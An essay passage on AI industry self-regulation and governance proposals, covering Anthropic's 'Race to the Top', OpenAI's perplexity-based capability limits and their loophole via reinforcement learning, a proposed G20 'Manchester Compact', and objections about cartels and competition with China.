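These steps don't bind rivals, but Amodei thinks a good example can influence them through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. Anthropic thus uses the recruiting advantage it gains by contrast with its rivals to raise the norm, though that advantage shrinks as more of them copy the practice.

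The main evidence for this effect is Amodei's account, which doesn't show how much rivals changed. He acknowledges that the strategy works best for the leading company, although staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic encourages others both to adopt better practices and to race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate.

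On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. They argued that cautious companies would fall behind without shared rules. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that they didn't say what the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

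OpenAI suggested measuring capability by *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed this a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Models predict text one small piece at a time. If a model gives the correct next piece an average probability of p, calculated as a geometric mean, then

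perplexity = 1/p

A model that always gives the correct piece a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. If that probability rises to one third, perplexity falls to 3. Because perplexity falls as a model improves, a limit would set a minimum perplexity.

Pachocki also published OpenAI's own results. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as admitting that this showed competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but saying that shared safety measures were more urgent. OpenAI gave up a real advantage by disclosing the results, so the disclosure is better evidence that it wants cooperation than a general statement of support.

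Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing the company's equivalent figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls the measure an excellent research tool but thinks using it as a limit has drawbacks, which a complete system for pacing AI would need to mitigate. He notes that the measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches models skills such as writing code.

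A developer could therefore stop just short of the limit in the first stage and then make its model much more capable in the second. A careful developer that followed the purpose of the rule could lose ground to a rival that followed only its wording, and outsiders would see both complying.

**The Manchester Compact.** On the day OpenAI published its proposal, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", which the Prime Minister's Office says would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States and China, so the compact could apply to developers that an American agreement would not cover. But its principles would restrain a company only if the company's own government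 enforced them.

These plans differ most in what they would do about a developer that refuses to cooperate.

| Proposal | Consequence for a developer that refuses |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's voluntary steps | None; it may gain ground on Anthropic |
| Amodei's proposed legislation | The government could block its models |
| OpenAI's capability limits | Not specified |
| A shared measure of capability | None in itself; the measure may show that it has passed a limit, if someone checks its figures |
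| Manchester Compact | Depends on its national government |

Only Amodei's legislation would clearly restrain an unwilling developer, and only where the law applied. Under the voluntary plans, one refusal could give every other developer a reason to withdraw, much as the competitor clauses let companies lower their safeguards.

### Objections and replies

The political communication scholar David Karpf (2026) thinks the AI industry can't be relied on to restrain itself. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he responds to Amodei's comparison between embedded AI evaluators and the supervisors who work inside banks. He argues that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties, while an evaluator who depends on a company's permission has no such power.

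Amodei's November proposal partly answers this, because it would make evaluators compulsory and let the government block models. Officials would still have to make difficult decisions with limited evidence. Lifland accepts this but thinks governments should have the power anyway, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's interests against their own. In the meantime, voluntary evaluators could help by making it harder for a company to claim safeguards it doesn't have.

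**An agreement could become a cartel.** The leading developers might use safety rules to divide the market, delay expensive improvements or keep out smaller competitors. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that commercial competition gives people choice and helps prevent concentration of power. An agreement could also protect its members' reputations without making them safer, as Responsible Care seems to have done.

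Felstead's conditions would reduce this danger, especially if officials rather than the companies decided when a pause should begin and end. Who bears the burden also matters, because a capability limit restricts the most advanced developers first, whereas an expensive licence for every developer would mainly hurt small ones. Companies could also exchange information about dangerous behaviour without discussing prices, customers or release dates.

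If American developers slowed down, foreign rivals would carry on, and a Chinese company might overtake them and ignore their rules. Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei tells people who oppose any slowdown for the same reason that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. Amodei's September plan combined export controls on China with an attempt to cooperate with it on safety.

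Lifland thinks the American lead is far too short. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing the race.

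As with the competitor clauses, how far a foreign rival's refusal justifies relaxing safeguards depends partly on the kind of danger. The refusal is a stronger argument for relaxing limits on help that a terrorist could get elsewhere than for relaxing controls on what a company's own models might do. Those controls can reduce the total risk even if China changes nothing.
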